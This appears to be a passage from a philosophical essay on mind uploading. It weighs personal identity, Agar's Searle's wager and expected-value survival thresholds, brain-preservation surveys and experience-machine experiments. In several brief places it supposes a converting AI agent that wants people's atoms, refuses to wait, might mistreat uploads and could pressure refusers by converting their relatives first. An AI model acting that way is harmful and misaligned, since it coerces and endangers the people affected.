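In one reply, the philosopher Ernest Sosa argues that someone who loves cubes and discovers that they are just six-sided solids with square faces should start valuing such solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Similarly, people who learn that survival is just a pattern of connections should value the pattern. Weir answers with the example of someone who values amethyst because he believes it magically prevents drunkenness. If he learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, he can reasonably lose interest.

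The two analogies fit people who want different things, though most people probably want both. If Maya wants to be alive next year because of her novel and her brother, the survival of her pattern gives her what she wants, and she is like the lover of cubes. If she wants next year's experiences to be *hers*, in a sense that no list of memories and intentions captures, she is like the man with the amethyst.

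Weir also considers two attempts to defend the importance of identity. Mark Johnston proposed that we go on caring about identity and extend our self-concern to copies only in bizarre cases. Weir points out that uploading is such a case. David Lewis held that a person who will divide was two people all along. This view fails when the agent later deletes one of two uploads. One of the two people has then died, even though someone psychologically continuous with her is still alive, so, as Lewis conceded, a person still has to choose between caring about identity and caring about continuity.

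The alternative is to believe in the deep further fact and argue that uploading preserves it. Chalmers's case for gradual uploading might help, since it begins with the plausible claim that Dave survives the replacement of 1% of his brain. Weir says that he could probably survive having 1% of his own brain replaced with a Lego brick, but not 100%. Unlike Lego, silicon circuits do the neurons' work, but this supports survival only if preserving the brain's functions preserves the person, which is the point in dispute. If the further fact is independent of everything physical and psychological, even a superintelligent agent would have no better grounds than anyone else for assuring Maya that she will survive.

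The dilemma seriously weakens the claim that conversion would let someone escape death, but it has less effect on the comparison between conversion and ordinary life. Weir says that he has little interest in future people who merely have his memories and plans, and would rather live on through children and philosophy articles. But on the view he is criticising, the man who wakes up in his bed tomorrow is also just someone with his memories and plans, and he presumably wants that man to have a good day. If he thinks he has some deeper connection to that man, he has adopted the view on the other side of the dilemma, on which conversion may well be fatal.

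### Reasons and comfort

Some people who accept a view like Parfit's are relaxed about it. In *What counts as death?*, Karnofsky says that he stops existing every moment and a new person takes his place. He cares about these successors much as he cares about friends, because they have so much in common with him and will continue his projects and relationships. He says it would be "chill" if someone vaporised him and made a copy elsewhere, and that he would think of it as teleporting.

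Karnofsky presents this view as how things feel to him, and some of his reasons support only that feeling. He suggests trying the view for a week and expects people to carry on as normal. But he also says that, in normal circumstances, concern for future selves works much like ordinary self-concern, so the week would go equally well if the view were false. The view also stops puzzles about copying from bothering him, but so would any rule applied without exceptions, including the rule that every scan is fatal.

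His better reason is that when he asks himself whether he would mind teleportation, he thinks about his projects and relationships rather than how quickly his atoms turn over. This is evidence about what matters to him, whether or not he is replaced every moment. But it supports conversion only for people who find the same thing when they ask themselves that question.

As further evidence, Hayworth tells of a man with an aneurysm who refuses an operation because surgeons would have to cool his brain to 10°C and stop its activity for an hour. The man assumes that nobody could come back from this, and he dies a week later. Surgeons do use this procedure, and patients recover, which refutes the idea that a person needs unbroken brain activity to survive. But these patients keep the same brain, so their recovery doesn't refute the idea that a person needs the same brain to survive.

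Hayworth also separates the "point of view self", the contents of experience at a given moment, from the "memory self", the store of memories, skills and habits that makes each person distinctive. The point of view self contains little. Clive Wearing, who lost his memories of his past to brain damage, can seem entirely normal while playing the piano. Hayworth thinks that a pianist whose memories were destroyed in mid-performance wouldn't notice until the music stopped. This is good evidence that nobody carries a unique feeling of being themselves from moment to moment. But Hayworth grants that science supplies only facts, and that each person must decide which self to identify with. If so, someone who refuses to be uploaded may have different values rather than the bad philosophy his title suggests.

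Mandik (2015), in *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy*, treats the debate over whether people survive uploading as a stalemate and doesn't claim that they do. He asks which view will still have believers in the end. In his example, Mary believes that she will survive as a backup, so she makes many copies, which inherit her belief and make more. Bob thinks backups are other people and makes none. After enough disasters, the only people left are those who share Mary's view.

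Lower standards for what counts as the same person spread even faster. Mandik cites an estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> bits for the information in a brain, and another of one terabyte, or 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, for a file of someone's recollections, beliefs and mannerisms. The storage for one brain would hold 125 of these files, so a believer who settles for the file leaves far more copies than one who insists on the brain. A program containing little except the conviction that it is Mary might leave even more. This kind of selection favors beliefs that need little storage to copy, which has no bearing on whether Mary gains anything.

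Mandik accepts that whether such a belief is rational is a separate question. He explains how someone could care about an upload by comparing it with caring about one's children, one's intellectual work or a favourite team. The comparison succeeds, but it supports a weaker claim than Parfit's. Parents want their children to flourish after they are gone, but few conclude that their own deaths will be about as good as survival.

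### Would ten uploads be better than one?

Once identity drops out, a second upload no longer threatens the first, and it may add something. Suppose the agent makes ten uploads of Maya and each gets 90 simulated years at 2 units, or 180 units in all. Ignore fading. Compared with the 200 units of her ordinary life:

- if her successors' lives add up, she gets 1,800 and gains 1,600;
- if she should take the average, she gets 180 and loses 20;
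- if only identity counts, and nobody with rivals is identical to her, she gets nothing and loses 200.

Gustafsson and Kosonen argue for adding. They compare three outcomes for someone about to upload, measured in years of equally good life:

| | First upload | Second upload | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | none | 4 | 4 |
| A+ | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

A+ contains everything in A plus an extra year of good life for another successor, so it should be at least as good as A. In B, the first upload has one year less than in A+ and the second has two years more. The person is related to both uploads in the way that matters, so B should be better than A+. B is therefore better than A, which matches the ranking by sums but not the ranking by averages.

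Averaging treats division as if the person had an equal chance of becoming each upload. This fits how people tend to imagine the future, by asking which experiences they will have. But it can favor adding an unhappy upload over adding happy ones. Starting with one upload worth 13, adding two mildly happy ones worth 1 each lowers the average to 5, while adding one unhappy one worth −1 lowers it only to 6, so an agent guided by averages would add the unhappy one. Counting only the best-off successor also fails, because Maya would then have no reason to object if the agent made an additional copy of her to torture.

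Adding also has the awkward result that a million uploads, each running for a little over four hours in the same simulated world, would be worth more than one upload who lives for 300 years. The million would be worth 0.001 units each, or 1,000 in total, while the one would get 600. Gustafsson and Kosonen accept conclusions of this kind. Many people would take it as a reason to question the step from A to A+, although it is difficult to say what is wrong with an extra year of good life.

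One possible objection is that nobody has the combined total. No upload in B lives for six years, and none of the million Mayas has more than an afternoon. No single moment of an ordinary life contains the whole either, but a person can remember earlier moments, while separate uploads can't remember each other's lives. Gustafsson and Kosonen point out, however, that uploads might merge as well as divide, leaving one mind with memories from every branch. If the agent arranged this, ten Mayas could each spend 90 years apart and end as one woman who remembered all 900 years.

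## How should someone choose while unsure of surviving?

Maya may have to answer the agent before philosophers settle whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be her. If she waits for them, she in effect refuses, so she needs a way to choose that takes her doubts into account.

### Searle's wager

The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that people in her position should refuse to upload, even if they think they would probably survive. He presents the choice as a bet on whether Ray Kurzweil or Searle is right. Kurzweil, an inventor who looks forward to uploading, believes that computers could genuinely think. Searle held that they only manipulate symbols without understanding them, which would make an upload mindless. Agar calls his argument Searle's wager, after Pascal's wager, which holds that doubters should try to believe in God because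 they would risk little and might gain an eternity in paradise.

| | Kurzweil is right | Searle is right |
|---|---|---|
| Don't upload | You live, with any enhancements that leave your brain intact, but miss out on greater ones | You live, with the same enhancements, and escape death |
| Upload and destroy the brain | You live longer, free of disease and with a far greater intellect | You are dead, and a machine that can't think replaces you |

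Refusing conversion keeps you alive whether or not you would have survived it. Agar still has to show that the possible loss from converting if you wouldn't survive outweighs the possible gain if you would.

Agar expects the loss to be enormous because people who can choose to upload will probably have centuries of healthy life ahead of them. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey uses the term "longevity escape velocity" for the point at which new treatments add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, and he thinks that anyone who reaches it could live for about a thousand years. Agar thinks this will probably happen before uploading becomes possible, since uploading requires a complete understanding of the brain, but he doesn't claim that it will happen soon.

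Agar thinks the gain from conversion would be smaller than it looks. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, though both are worth $100,000 on average, because the first million already buys much of what they want. Similarly, a long, healthy life with a moderately improved brain would satisfy most of the desires people have now. A vastly enhanced mind might also stop caring about what the person used to love. Agar suspects most parents would find the thought of no longer caring about their children as chilling as the thought of no longer being able to protect them.

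Agar also applies the argument to gradual uploading, at whatever stage the electronics replace the neurons as the main vehicle of the person's mind. But his table omits the possibility that the upload is conscious but is somebody else. Maya would be dead in that case, so for her it belongs in the right-hand column. Her chance of surviving is the chance that the upload is conscious, multiplied by the chance that a conscious upload would be her.

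### How likely does death have to be?

Agar writes that a nonzero probability that Searle is correct is "all that the Wager requires". Levy (2011) objects in *Searle's Wager* that a rule against doing anything that might entail death forbids too much to guide action. The philosopher John Danaher goes through the objection in a series of posts carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The rule would forbid crossing the road. It would also forbid the brain implants that Agar welcomes, since there is some chance that replacing even one part of the brain would end consciousness.

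Levy is right that the odds matter. Pascal could ignore them because an infinite prize is worth any finite stake at any odds above zero, but uploading offers only a finite prize, as Agar's own paper acknowledges shortly after the sentence Levy attacked. According to Danaher's *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar's reply to Levy, *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012), concedes the point and argues that the risk is still high enough. Agar appeals to epistemic modesty, the idea that you should take seriously the possibility that you are wrong when people who disagree with you have equally good access to the facts and no ulterior motive. Someone who is 80% sure that computers can think may argue for that view enthusiastically, but must still allow up to a 20% chance that Searle is right that they can't. Agar holds that a 20% chance, or even less, is enough to make uploading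 irrational.

To support this, Agar imagines an omniscient being who offers a bet on your philosophical commitments. If they are true, you win a little money, and if they are false, you die. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he wouldn't bet his life on it. Danaher complains that this merely restates the wager. The example also makes the wager argument look stronger than it is. Hardly anyone would accept a 20% chance of death for a little money, whatever the bet was about, but uploading might offer centuries of life.

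Levy also objects, in an argument the IEET series covers too, that Agar judges the benefits of uploading as people would see them today but the risks as people with very long lives would see them. A person of ordinary means might take £1 million for certain over a 1% chance of £150 million, but a multimillionaire might well choose the gamble. Similarly, people who already have long lives and improved brains might find the further benefits of uploading worth a risk. The comparison is flawed, though, because a multimillionaire who loses the gamble still has his millions, while an uploader who loses is dead.

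### Forty years against fourteen hundred

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the example of a coin toss that costs $1 to play and pays $3 on heads. The player gains $2 half the time and loses $1 half the time, so playing is worth 50 cents on average.

For Maya, suppose that uploading offers 1,400 years if she survives and that she has 40 years left otherwise. Suppose also that every year is equally good, that being dead counts as zero, and that no outcome is worse than death. If *p* is her chance of surviving, uploading has the higher expected value when

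$$p \times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{so} \quad p > \frac{40}{1400} \approx 2.9\%.$$

Both figures come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses them to ask whether launching superintelligent AI at once, rather than never, would lengthen the lives of people now alive. The 40 is roughly global life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age of a little over 30. The 1,400 is how long people would live on average if medicine held everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. With these figures, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance that the AI kills everyone is below 97%. Bostrom mentions uploading only in passing, as a more radical possibility that could make lives vastly longer, and he puts digital minds with moral status among the "arcane" matters his paper leaves aside. In the forum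 version of the paper, he also advises against fixating too much on the specific numbers.

What Maya should do depends heavily on what she would have otherwise.

| Life without uploading | Chance of survival needed |
|---|---|
| One more day | About 0.0002%, or one in 500,000 |
| 40 years | 2.9% |
| 1,000 years, thanks to medicine | 71% |
| 1,400 years, thanks to medicine | 100% |

The last row is there because Bostrom's 1,400 years are for people with rejuvenated *biological* bodies. If the agent could give Maya those years in her own body, an uploaded life of the same length and quality would add nothing, and any risk would count against it, so uploading would have to offer a longer or better life. If the simulated years are worse, she needs a higher chance of surviving. With her 40 years at 5 units each and the simulated years at 2, as in the earlier example, she needs a 7% chance. If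 medicine could give her 1,000 years instead of 40, even certain survival wouldn't be enough.

Agar's conclusion doesn't quite follow from his numbers. At 80%, uploading yields 1,120 years on average, which is more than 1,000. He also needs the point about the lottery, that extra years are worth less to someone who already has many. Suppose the value of a life rises with the square root of its length. The thresholds become 17% for someone with 40 years left and 85% for someone with 1,000. An 80% chance is then too low for the person with 1,000 years, so refusing is rational for them, but it is still far more than enough for the person with 40.

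### If the medicine never comes

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller objects that refusing to upload isn't as safe as Agar claims. In a review of Agar's book *Humanity's End*, quoted in a forum discussion also called *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, he points out that the whole purpose of uploading is to escape death, which is unavoidable for anyone with an organic body. Agar avoids this objection only by expecting medicine to solve the problem first, which Hauskeller finds "curiously techno-optimistic". Yet Hauskeller also calls the idea of uploading ludicrous, and his *My Brain, My Mind, and I* (2012) questions the philosophical assumptions behind it.

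Agar makes an exception for a person with terminal cancer if uploading arrives well before the life-extending medicine. She would have little or nothing to lose and might rationally try it. Agar thinks this order of events is unlikely, but Danaher doesn't see why that should matter to the person choosing, since by then the treatments will either be available to her or not.

Someone who is still healthy can include the uncertainty about medicine in the calculation. If there is a 10% chance that treatments arrive in time to give Maya 1,000 years, and otherwise she gets 40, she can expect 136 years without uploading, and the threshold is just under 10%. If the chance is 50%, she can expect 520 years and the threshold is 37%. Hauskeller is therefore right that the wager depends on a medical forecast. But even a low probability of effective treatment makes a large difference, because a 10% chance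 of 1,000 years is worth 100 expected years, more than the 40 she can count on.

All of these sums also depend on Maya having to choose now or never. If the offer stays open, she can live her 40 years and upload on her deathbed. With a 50% chance of surviving, uploading today is worth 700 years, while waiting is worth 40 + 700, or 740. She could miss her chance by dying suddenly or because the agent withdraws the offer, so waiting is better only if she is more than about 94% sure of still being able to upload at the end. The forum post predicts something similar in practice, with people uploading either nondestructively or after death.

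An agent that wants her atoms now may refuse to wait.

### When surviving is the danger

The sums so far treat death as the worst result. But an upload could have a terrible life, for example if, as a comment in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* mentions, someone copied it and tortured the copies. Suppose that if Maya survives, there is a probability *b* that her 1,400 years are as bad as the hoped-for years are good. The expected value of uploading becomes

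$$p\,[(1-b) \times 1400 - b \times 1400] = p\,(1-2b) \times 1400.$$

Each additional percentage point of *b* lowers the chance of a good life and raises the chance of a bad one.

| Chance of a terrible life, if she survives | Survival needed against 40 years | Survival needed against 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9% | 71% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 89% |
| 25% | 5.7% | Never worth it |
| 40% | 14% | Never worth it |
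| 50% | Never worth it | Never worth it |

For someone whom medicine would keep alive for another 1,000 years, a 15% chance of a terrible life is enough to rule out uploading, even if she is certain to survive. For someone with 40 years left, the threshold stays low until *b* gets close to half. At exactly half, even a person who will die tomorrow should refuse, because uploading is worth nothing on average and she would lose her last day. If *b* is above half, as when Maya thinks the agent will probably mistreat its uploads, she has more reason to avoid the scan the more likely she is to survive it.

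Assuming that the worst life is only as bad as the best life is good may be too optimistic. If a terrible year is three times as bad as a good year is good, uploading stops being worthwhile for anyone once *b* reaches 25%.

### What neuroscientists and doctors expect

Maya's chance of surviving depends partly on whether a scan could capture what matters in her brain. The nearest evidence comes from surveys about preserving the brains of dying people. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, some of them specialists in how the brain stores memories. Of all the respondents, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories are mainly stored in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons, but they reached no consensus on exactly which features or scales are critical.

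The survey described aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the brain with chemicals and then cools it. Neuroscientists estimated the chance that a brain successfully preserved this way would keep enough information to decode, in theory, at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41%, according to *How likely is brain preservation to work*, but the answers clustered around two values, one near 10%, so the neuroscientists disagreed more than the median suggests. Their median estimate of the chance that someone could in theory build a whole-brain emulation from a preserved brain was also about 40%, and Gizmodo's *This survey asked neuroscientists if memories can be extracted from the dead* notes that the answers varied widely.

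Zeleznikow-Johnston and his colleagues then asked 334 American doctors about an ideal case. An elderly patient who wanted preservation has a cardiac arrest, a team preserves him within minutes, and imaging and biopsies confirm that his brain's structure is intact down to the synapses. The doctors' median estimate of the probability that he could eventually be revived was 25%, as Zeleznikow-Johnston reports in *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* When asked how plausible some form of revival was, 28% of the doctors found it plausible and 47% implausible. Zeleznikow-Johnston compares the 25% with treatments that doctors already use, such as an emergency operation to open the chest, after which about 8% of patients survive to leave hospital, though he warns that this compares guesses with measured results.

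He says openly that he wants preservation to work, and he has published the raw data and invited sceptics to repeat the survey. A bigger limitation for Maya is that he and his colleagues asked the neuroscientists only about an emulation that faithfully reproduced the original brain's behaviour, not about whether it would be conscious or the same person.

A rough estimate of her chance of surviving has to include those doubts again. Suppose the emulation has a 40% chance of working, the earlier illustrative 53% chance of being conscious if it works, and a one-in-three chance of being her if it is conscious. The last figure is based on the roughly one-third of philosophers who called uploading survival, among those who took a side. Her overall chance is then about 7%. If the converting agent had perfect technology, the emulation would be certain to work, and her chance would rise to about 18%.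 Both figures are well above the 2.9% that someone with 40 years left needs and far below the 71% that someone with 1,000 years left needs.

The product is unreliable, however. Some of the "death" answers probably reflected doubts about consciousness, so the calculation may count those doubts twice. Danaher also warns that combining enough uncertain propositions can make virtually anything look improbable.

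### Can a philosophical doubt have odds?

A surgeon can base an estimated 3% chance of survival on what happened to past patients. Nobody could estimate the odds for uploading this way, even after a million people had done it, because the uploads would all say they had survived, whether or not the original people had.

Agar considers whether a more careful experiment would help, in which surgeons replace the parts of your brain that do arithmetic with an implant, keep the originals safe, and ask whether multiplying 5 by 5 still feels the same. He thinks you might notice no difference even if Searle was right, because the answer 25 would arrive in your awareness just as before. If the surgeons went on to replace other parts, you might never discover what you had lost because you would never fail at anything, like a patient with Alzheimer's whose electronic assistant supplies every forgotten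 name.

Maya should still consider the probabilities. If she uploads without doing so, she is acting as though her chance of survival were close to 100%, which is harder to defend than a rough estimate. But she can't estimate that chance precisely enough to rely on a threshold of 2.9%. Thinking about Searle won't tell her whether her confidence is 2% or 5%, yet her life depends on the difference if she follows the calculation. The calculation is a good guide when every probability she could honestly hold is on the same side of the threshold, as it is for someone who would otherwise die tomorrow and doesn't fear a terrible life.

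Large promises make the problem worse. If the agent offers a million years, the threshold for someone with 40 years left falls to 0.004%, and the agent can lower it further by promising more years. *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* objects to dismissing a bet as Pascal's wager merely because the payoff is large, such as a thousand extra years from freezing one's body. That objection is fair when the odds are decent. But when the odds are a few in a hundred thousand and rest only on a philosophical hunch, the bet looks worthwhile only because the promised life is so long.

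Some commenters in the forum discussion reject the calculation altogether. One argues that if Agar can introduce a risk that nobody could ever detect, his opponents can too, such as the risk that every newborn mind silently vanishes within hours unless it is uploaded. Agar can reply by appealing to epistemic modesty, because informed people believe Searle and nobody believes this. A more serious version of the objection relies on the view, close to Karnofsky's, that a person stops existing at every moment anyway. But on that view Maya won't be there to enjoy her 40 years either, so if she cares about identity, the possibility lowers the value of both options by the same amount and shouldn't affect her choice.

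Another commenter compares rival theories of mind to different languages, which aren't true or false, and concludes that it makes no sense to give each theory a probability and take an average. This view is hard to accept about consciousness. If the agent runs Maya's upload through a painful illness, either the upload feels pain or it doesn't, even if no one else can find out which, and she can reasonably be 53% sure that it does.

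The comment is more convincing about identity. If Parfit is right, whether the upload is Maya is not a further fact that she could be unsure about. She would still have to decide how many of the upload's years to count, given what she wants from survival. A one-in-three chance of "being the same person" would misdescribe that decision, unless she thought that Parfit might be wrong and that such a fact might exist.

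## Is life in a simulated world a worse life?

Even if the upload is conscious and is Maya, she could still have exchanged a better life for a worse one. In the earlier example, a simulated year was worth 2 units to her and an ordinary year 5, because she found the simulated world a bit thin. But a capable agent could presumably fix anything she noticed. If every day feels at least as good as before, it isn't obvious that anything is missing. Philosophers have argued about cases like this for 50 years.

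### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people any experience they want. Someone who plugs in floats in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, and feels as if they are writing a great novel or making a friend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes the version Nozick published in 1989, in which people plug in for the rest of their lives and forget doing so. Friendly aliens provide machines for everybody, so nobody has to stay outside to look after anyone else.

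Nozick thought people would refuse to plug into the experience machine, for three reasons. First, they want to do things, not only feel as if they are doing them. Second, they want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. Third, the machine would confine them to a human-made world and cut them off from any deeper reality.

If refusing is the better choice for the person who refuses, hedonism is false, because life in the machine contains more pleasure. The same goes for any theory on which only experiences can make a life better or worse. For decades most philosophers considered this argument decisive. But the fact that most people want something doesn't prove that it is good for them. Most people want to be rich, for example. The better version of the argument is that so many people want contact with reality because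 it is good for them, and that no other explanation of their choice is as good. Other explanations of why people refuse would therefore weaken it.

### How conversion differs from the machine

Hands and Cities, a philosophy blog, lists four things that machine cases often leave open: whether the simulated world contains other conscious people, how wrong you are about that world, how wrong you are about the real one, and whether you know you are in a machine. Conversion is compatible with any combination of answers. In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky describes a fairly good combination, in which digital people live in a shared world, marry, have jobs and email their biological friends, and the law requires that they know what they are.

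An upload can also make real choices. In Nozick's machine people select their experiences in advance, so a person who seems to be writing a great novel doesn't choose the words. If Maya writes a novel in a simulated study, her own mind chooses every word, and she produces a novel. Nozick's complaint about merely seeming to do things doesn't apply to her writing, though it would still apply if she seemed to climb Everest. She isn't a blob either, since she can be patient or funny or mean to people. Courage is harder to show, at least in a world like Equestria, where anyone who "dies" wakes up in hospital. His complaint about an artificial world applies in full, because the agent has made everything around her.

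She also has no body to go back to. In the 1974 version, people came out of the tank every two years to choose their next experiences. In one experiment, 9% of those who refused said that coming out would be depressing. Maya can't come out at all, but Karnofsky points out that digital people could still see the real world through cameras and act in it through robots.

### What people choose

Several researchers have asked people what they would do. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He asked undergraduates to imagine learning that their brains had been plugged into a machine by mistake, that their whole lives so far had been a computer program, and that they could stay or unplug. One group was told nothing about their real lives, another was told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third was told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The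 Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers gave first-year students one of seven scenarios each. One was Nozick's own, and another was about a stranger called Boris, who has just found out that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose the machine or reality for the rest of his life, and the students said which would be best for him, ignoring the effects on others. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

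Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared a short version of Nozick's experience machine case with one in which a pill provides the pleasure. The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked academic philosophers whether they would enter the machine.

| Who answered | The choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| 1,642 philosophers, PhilPapers | Enter the machine, details left open | 13% |
| 79 students, Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
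| Hindriks and Douven's participants | Enter the machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven's participants | Take the pill | 53% |
| 24 students, De Brigard | Stay in, real life unknown | 46% |
| 24 students, De Brigard | Stay in, real life is prison | 87% |
| 24 students, De Brigard | Stay in, real life is luxury in Monaco | 50% |
| About 80 students, Weijers | Boris, with the machine far more enjoyable | 55% |
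| 81 online participants, Rowland | Boris, with both lives equally happy | 10% |

The pill result is less relevant to life in a simulation than it seems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the pill changes how people feel about the world but not what they perceive, so someone who takes it still lives among real things.

### Is it only status quo bias?

De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they have had so far, whether or not it is real. This is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. If people cared mostly about reality, far more than half of the Monaco group should have left the machine.

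But his evidence is weak. With 24 students in each group, only one more student chose to leave for an unknown life than for a life in Monaco. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports only the 13% who unplugged in the prison group, as if it were the result for all the students, which makes the reversal look much larger than it was. Hardly anyone wants to go to prison, whether or not the prison is real. Rowland also points out that reversing the question doesn't remove the bias, because it now favours the machine.

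Boris's case is a better test because he has no single status quo. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, breaks down the 40-point gap between his students' answers about Nozick's machine and about Boris. Removing irrelevant factors from the story accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality for another 12. Only the last change deals directly with the status quo. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce status quo bias, since people are less influenced by attachment to their own lives, but even counting both changes, the bias explains only about 24 of the 40 points.

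Some of the rest comes from people not accepting the story. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that broke its rules, such as the machine going wrong. Philosophers are no better at this. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Guido Löhr reports evidence against the idea that training protects them from such biases, and he found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the case, compared with 39% of other people. The philosophers' low figure in the PhilPapers survey therefore shouldn't carry extra weight. Bourget and Chalmers, in *Editors' thoughts*, also say that perhaps they should have asked whether entering was rational. (For someone facing an actual conversion, a fear that the machine will go wrong breaks no rules. But it is a fear about risk, and says nothing about how good the life would be if it worked.)

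Even for Boris, 45% of the students chose reality, although he would enjoy it much less. Status quo bias explains neither this result nor why 73 of Rowland's 81 participants chose reality when both lives were equally happy.

Rowland suggests that many people value both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight. Suppose *R* is the amount that contact with reality adds to a life, apart from any pleasure it brings. The machine is then the better choice when

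$$P_{\text{machine}} - P_{\text{reality}} > R,$$

where *P* is the value of the pleasure in each life. Rowland set the left side to zero, so anyone who thinks *R* is even slightly above zero should choose reality. Even a hedonist with a small doubt about hedonism should choose it, since reality costs nothing extra. His result therefore shows that most people think reality counts for something, but not that it counts for much. The students who chose reality for Boris are better evidence that it counts for a lot, since they gave up a good deal of his pleasure for it.

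For Maya, the length of the simulated life can matter more than *R*. Her 40 ordinary years are worth 200 units, so 300 simulated years would be worth more if each were worth over 0.67 units or so (200/300). Living in a simulation would have to remove about 87% of the value of an ordinary year before conversion harmed her. As before, this comparison changes if medicine could give her the same number of years in her own body.

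### Virtual realism

Chalmers denies that a life in a simulated world loses much. In *Reality+* (2022) he defends virtual realism, the view that virtual things are real. A virtual chair is a pattern of data in a computer that stops a virtual cup from falling and makes people see a chair. Chalmers thinks anything with such effects is real, even if it is made of bits instead of wood. He also thinks that all value comes from consciousness. Conscious experiences have value, and so do the things conscious creatures care about and their relations with each other. All of these can exist in a virtual world, so in his view a life there can be as meaningful as one outside. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) draws support from Second Life, an existing online world in which people find meaning and fulfilment.

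Chalmers thinks that more than pleasure and pain matters, so he isn't defending hedonism. To show this, he imagines a "philosophical Vulcan", a conscious being that thinks, perceives and pursues goals but never feels anything good or bad. He says it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. If hedonism were true, death would take nothing good from the Vulcan. A hedonist could reply that killing it is wrong for reasons unrelated to its welfare, but would still have to say that a long career in science did the Vulcan no good, which is at least odd.

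One reply to virtual realism is that a virtual thing can be real without being the thing people wanted. A virtual kitten is a real pattern of data, but it is not a kitten. Chalmers accepts this. Some things do carry over into virtual worlds, though, and a virtual conversation is still a conversation. How much Maya loses therefore depends on what her life consists of. Her novel, chess and marriage could all carry over. Her garden would not, and someone who has spent 30 years breeding real roses may reasonably think that most of what she cared about has gone.

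Some philosophers, including Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman, hold instead that virtual objects are fictions and that people in virtual worlds are playing a sophisticated game of make-believe. This is plausible for someone who wears a headset and takes it off to have dinner. It fits an upload like Maya less well, because she has no other life to go back to. Only virtual bread can stop her hunger, and if the agent lets the virtual winter get cold, she really is miserable.

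A more serious problem is that the agent can arrange how things turn out. Chalmers answers Nozick's complaint about artificial worlds by pointing out that many people live well in cities, which are also artificial. But the builders of a city don't arrange for its residents' projects to succeed. If the agent makes sure that Maya's novel succeeds, she still wrote it, but its success is no longer much of an achievement. The agent could avoid this by leaving some things alone, even when it could easily make them go well. Maya would then have some bad years, and a hedonist would see little point in them.

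### Companions who were made to please

People seem to value reality in large part for the other people in it. Weijers offered 140 Americans a permanent life in a machine, far more enjoyable than normal life and free of illness. The machine would contain enhanced versions of their favourite people but no real people. 42% said accepting would be best for them. Another 101 people read the same offer but were also told that their family and friends had all moved into their own machines and were out of reach. Of this group, 68% said accepting would be best for them.

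Most of those 68% would presumably have liked their real families back, but that was no longer possible in the real world. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) concludes that reality matters less than people do, and asks whether wanting to keep one's relationships is a bias at all. The philosopher Basil Smith had argued that it isn't, because leaving the life you know means losing particular people, which is a good reason to stay. This seems right, and it means that an agent giving everyone an individual universe, as Yampolskiy proposes, could make conversion harder to refuse just by converting people's relatives first.

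The agent chooses Maya's companions. They could be other uploads, such as her actual brother, or new conscious minds designed to like her, or characters with no minds. Hedonists compare them only by how much she enjoys their company. The designed companions may well be the best by that measure, because they would be less likely than her brother to forget her birthday or otherwise disappoint her.

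Objective-list theorists would object to mindless companions for the same reason they would object to the mindless copy of her brother. The usual argument for their view uses Shelly Kagan's example of a deceived businessman, who is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when all of them are pretending for their own gain. Most people think his life is worse than one that feels exactly the same but in which the love and respect are genuine. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that moral considerations distort judgements like this. In similar pairs of cases, one life also does more good for the world, and people may be counting that. This explanation is less convincing for the businessman, because people would probably still pity him even if he ran a hospital that saved just as many lives in both versions.

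Designed minds are a harder case. Butterscotch, the girlfriend CelestAI made for David, isn't pretending, so if she is conscious, she really does love him. Being built to love him need not make her love worth less, since babies evolved to be attached to whoever looks after them and parents don't value that attachment less. But there seems to be no real chance that Butterscotch would find David tiresome, and you learn nothing from the approval of a friend who could never be disappointed in you. On an objective list, this is probably a real friendship but not a very good one. An agent could improve it by making minds with their own tastes and letting them choose their friends, though they might not choose David.

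On the preference theory, the answer depends on what David wants. Butterscotch completely fulfils his desire if he only wants somebody to love him, but she can't if he wants to be chosen by somebody who might have chosen another man.

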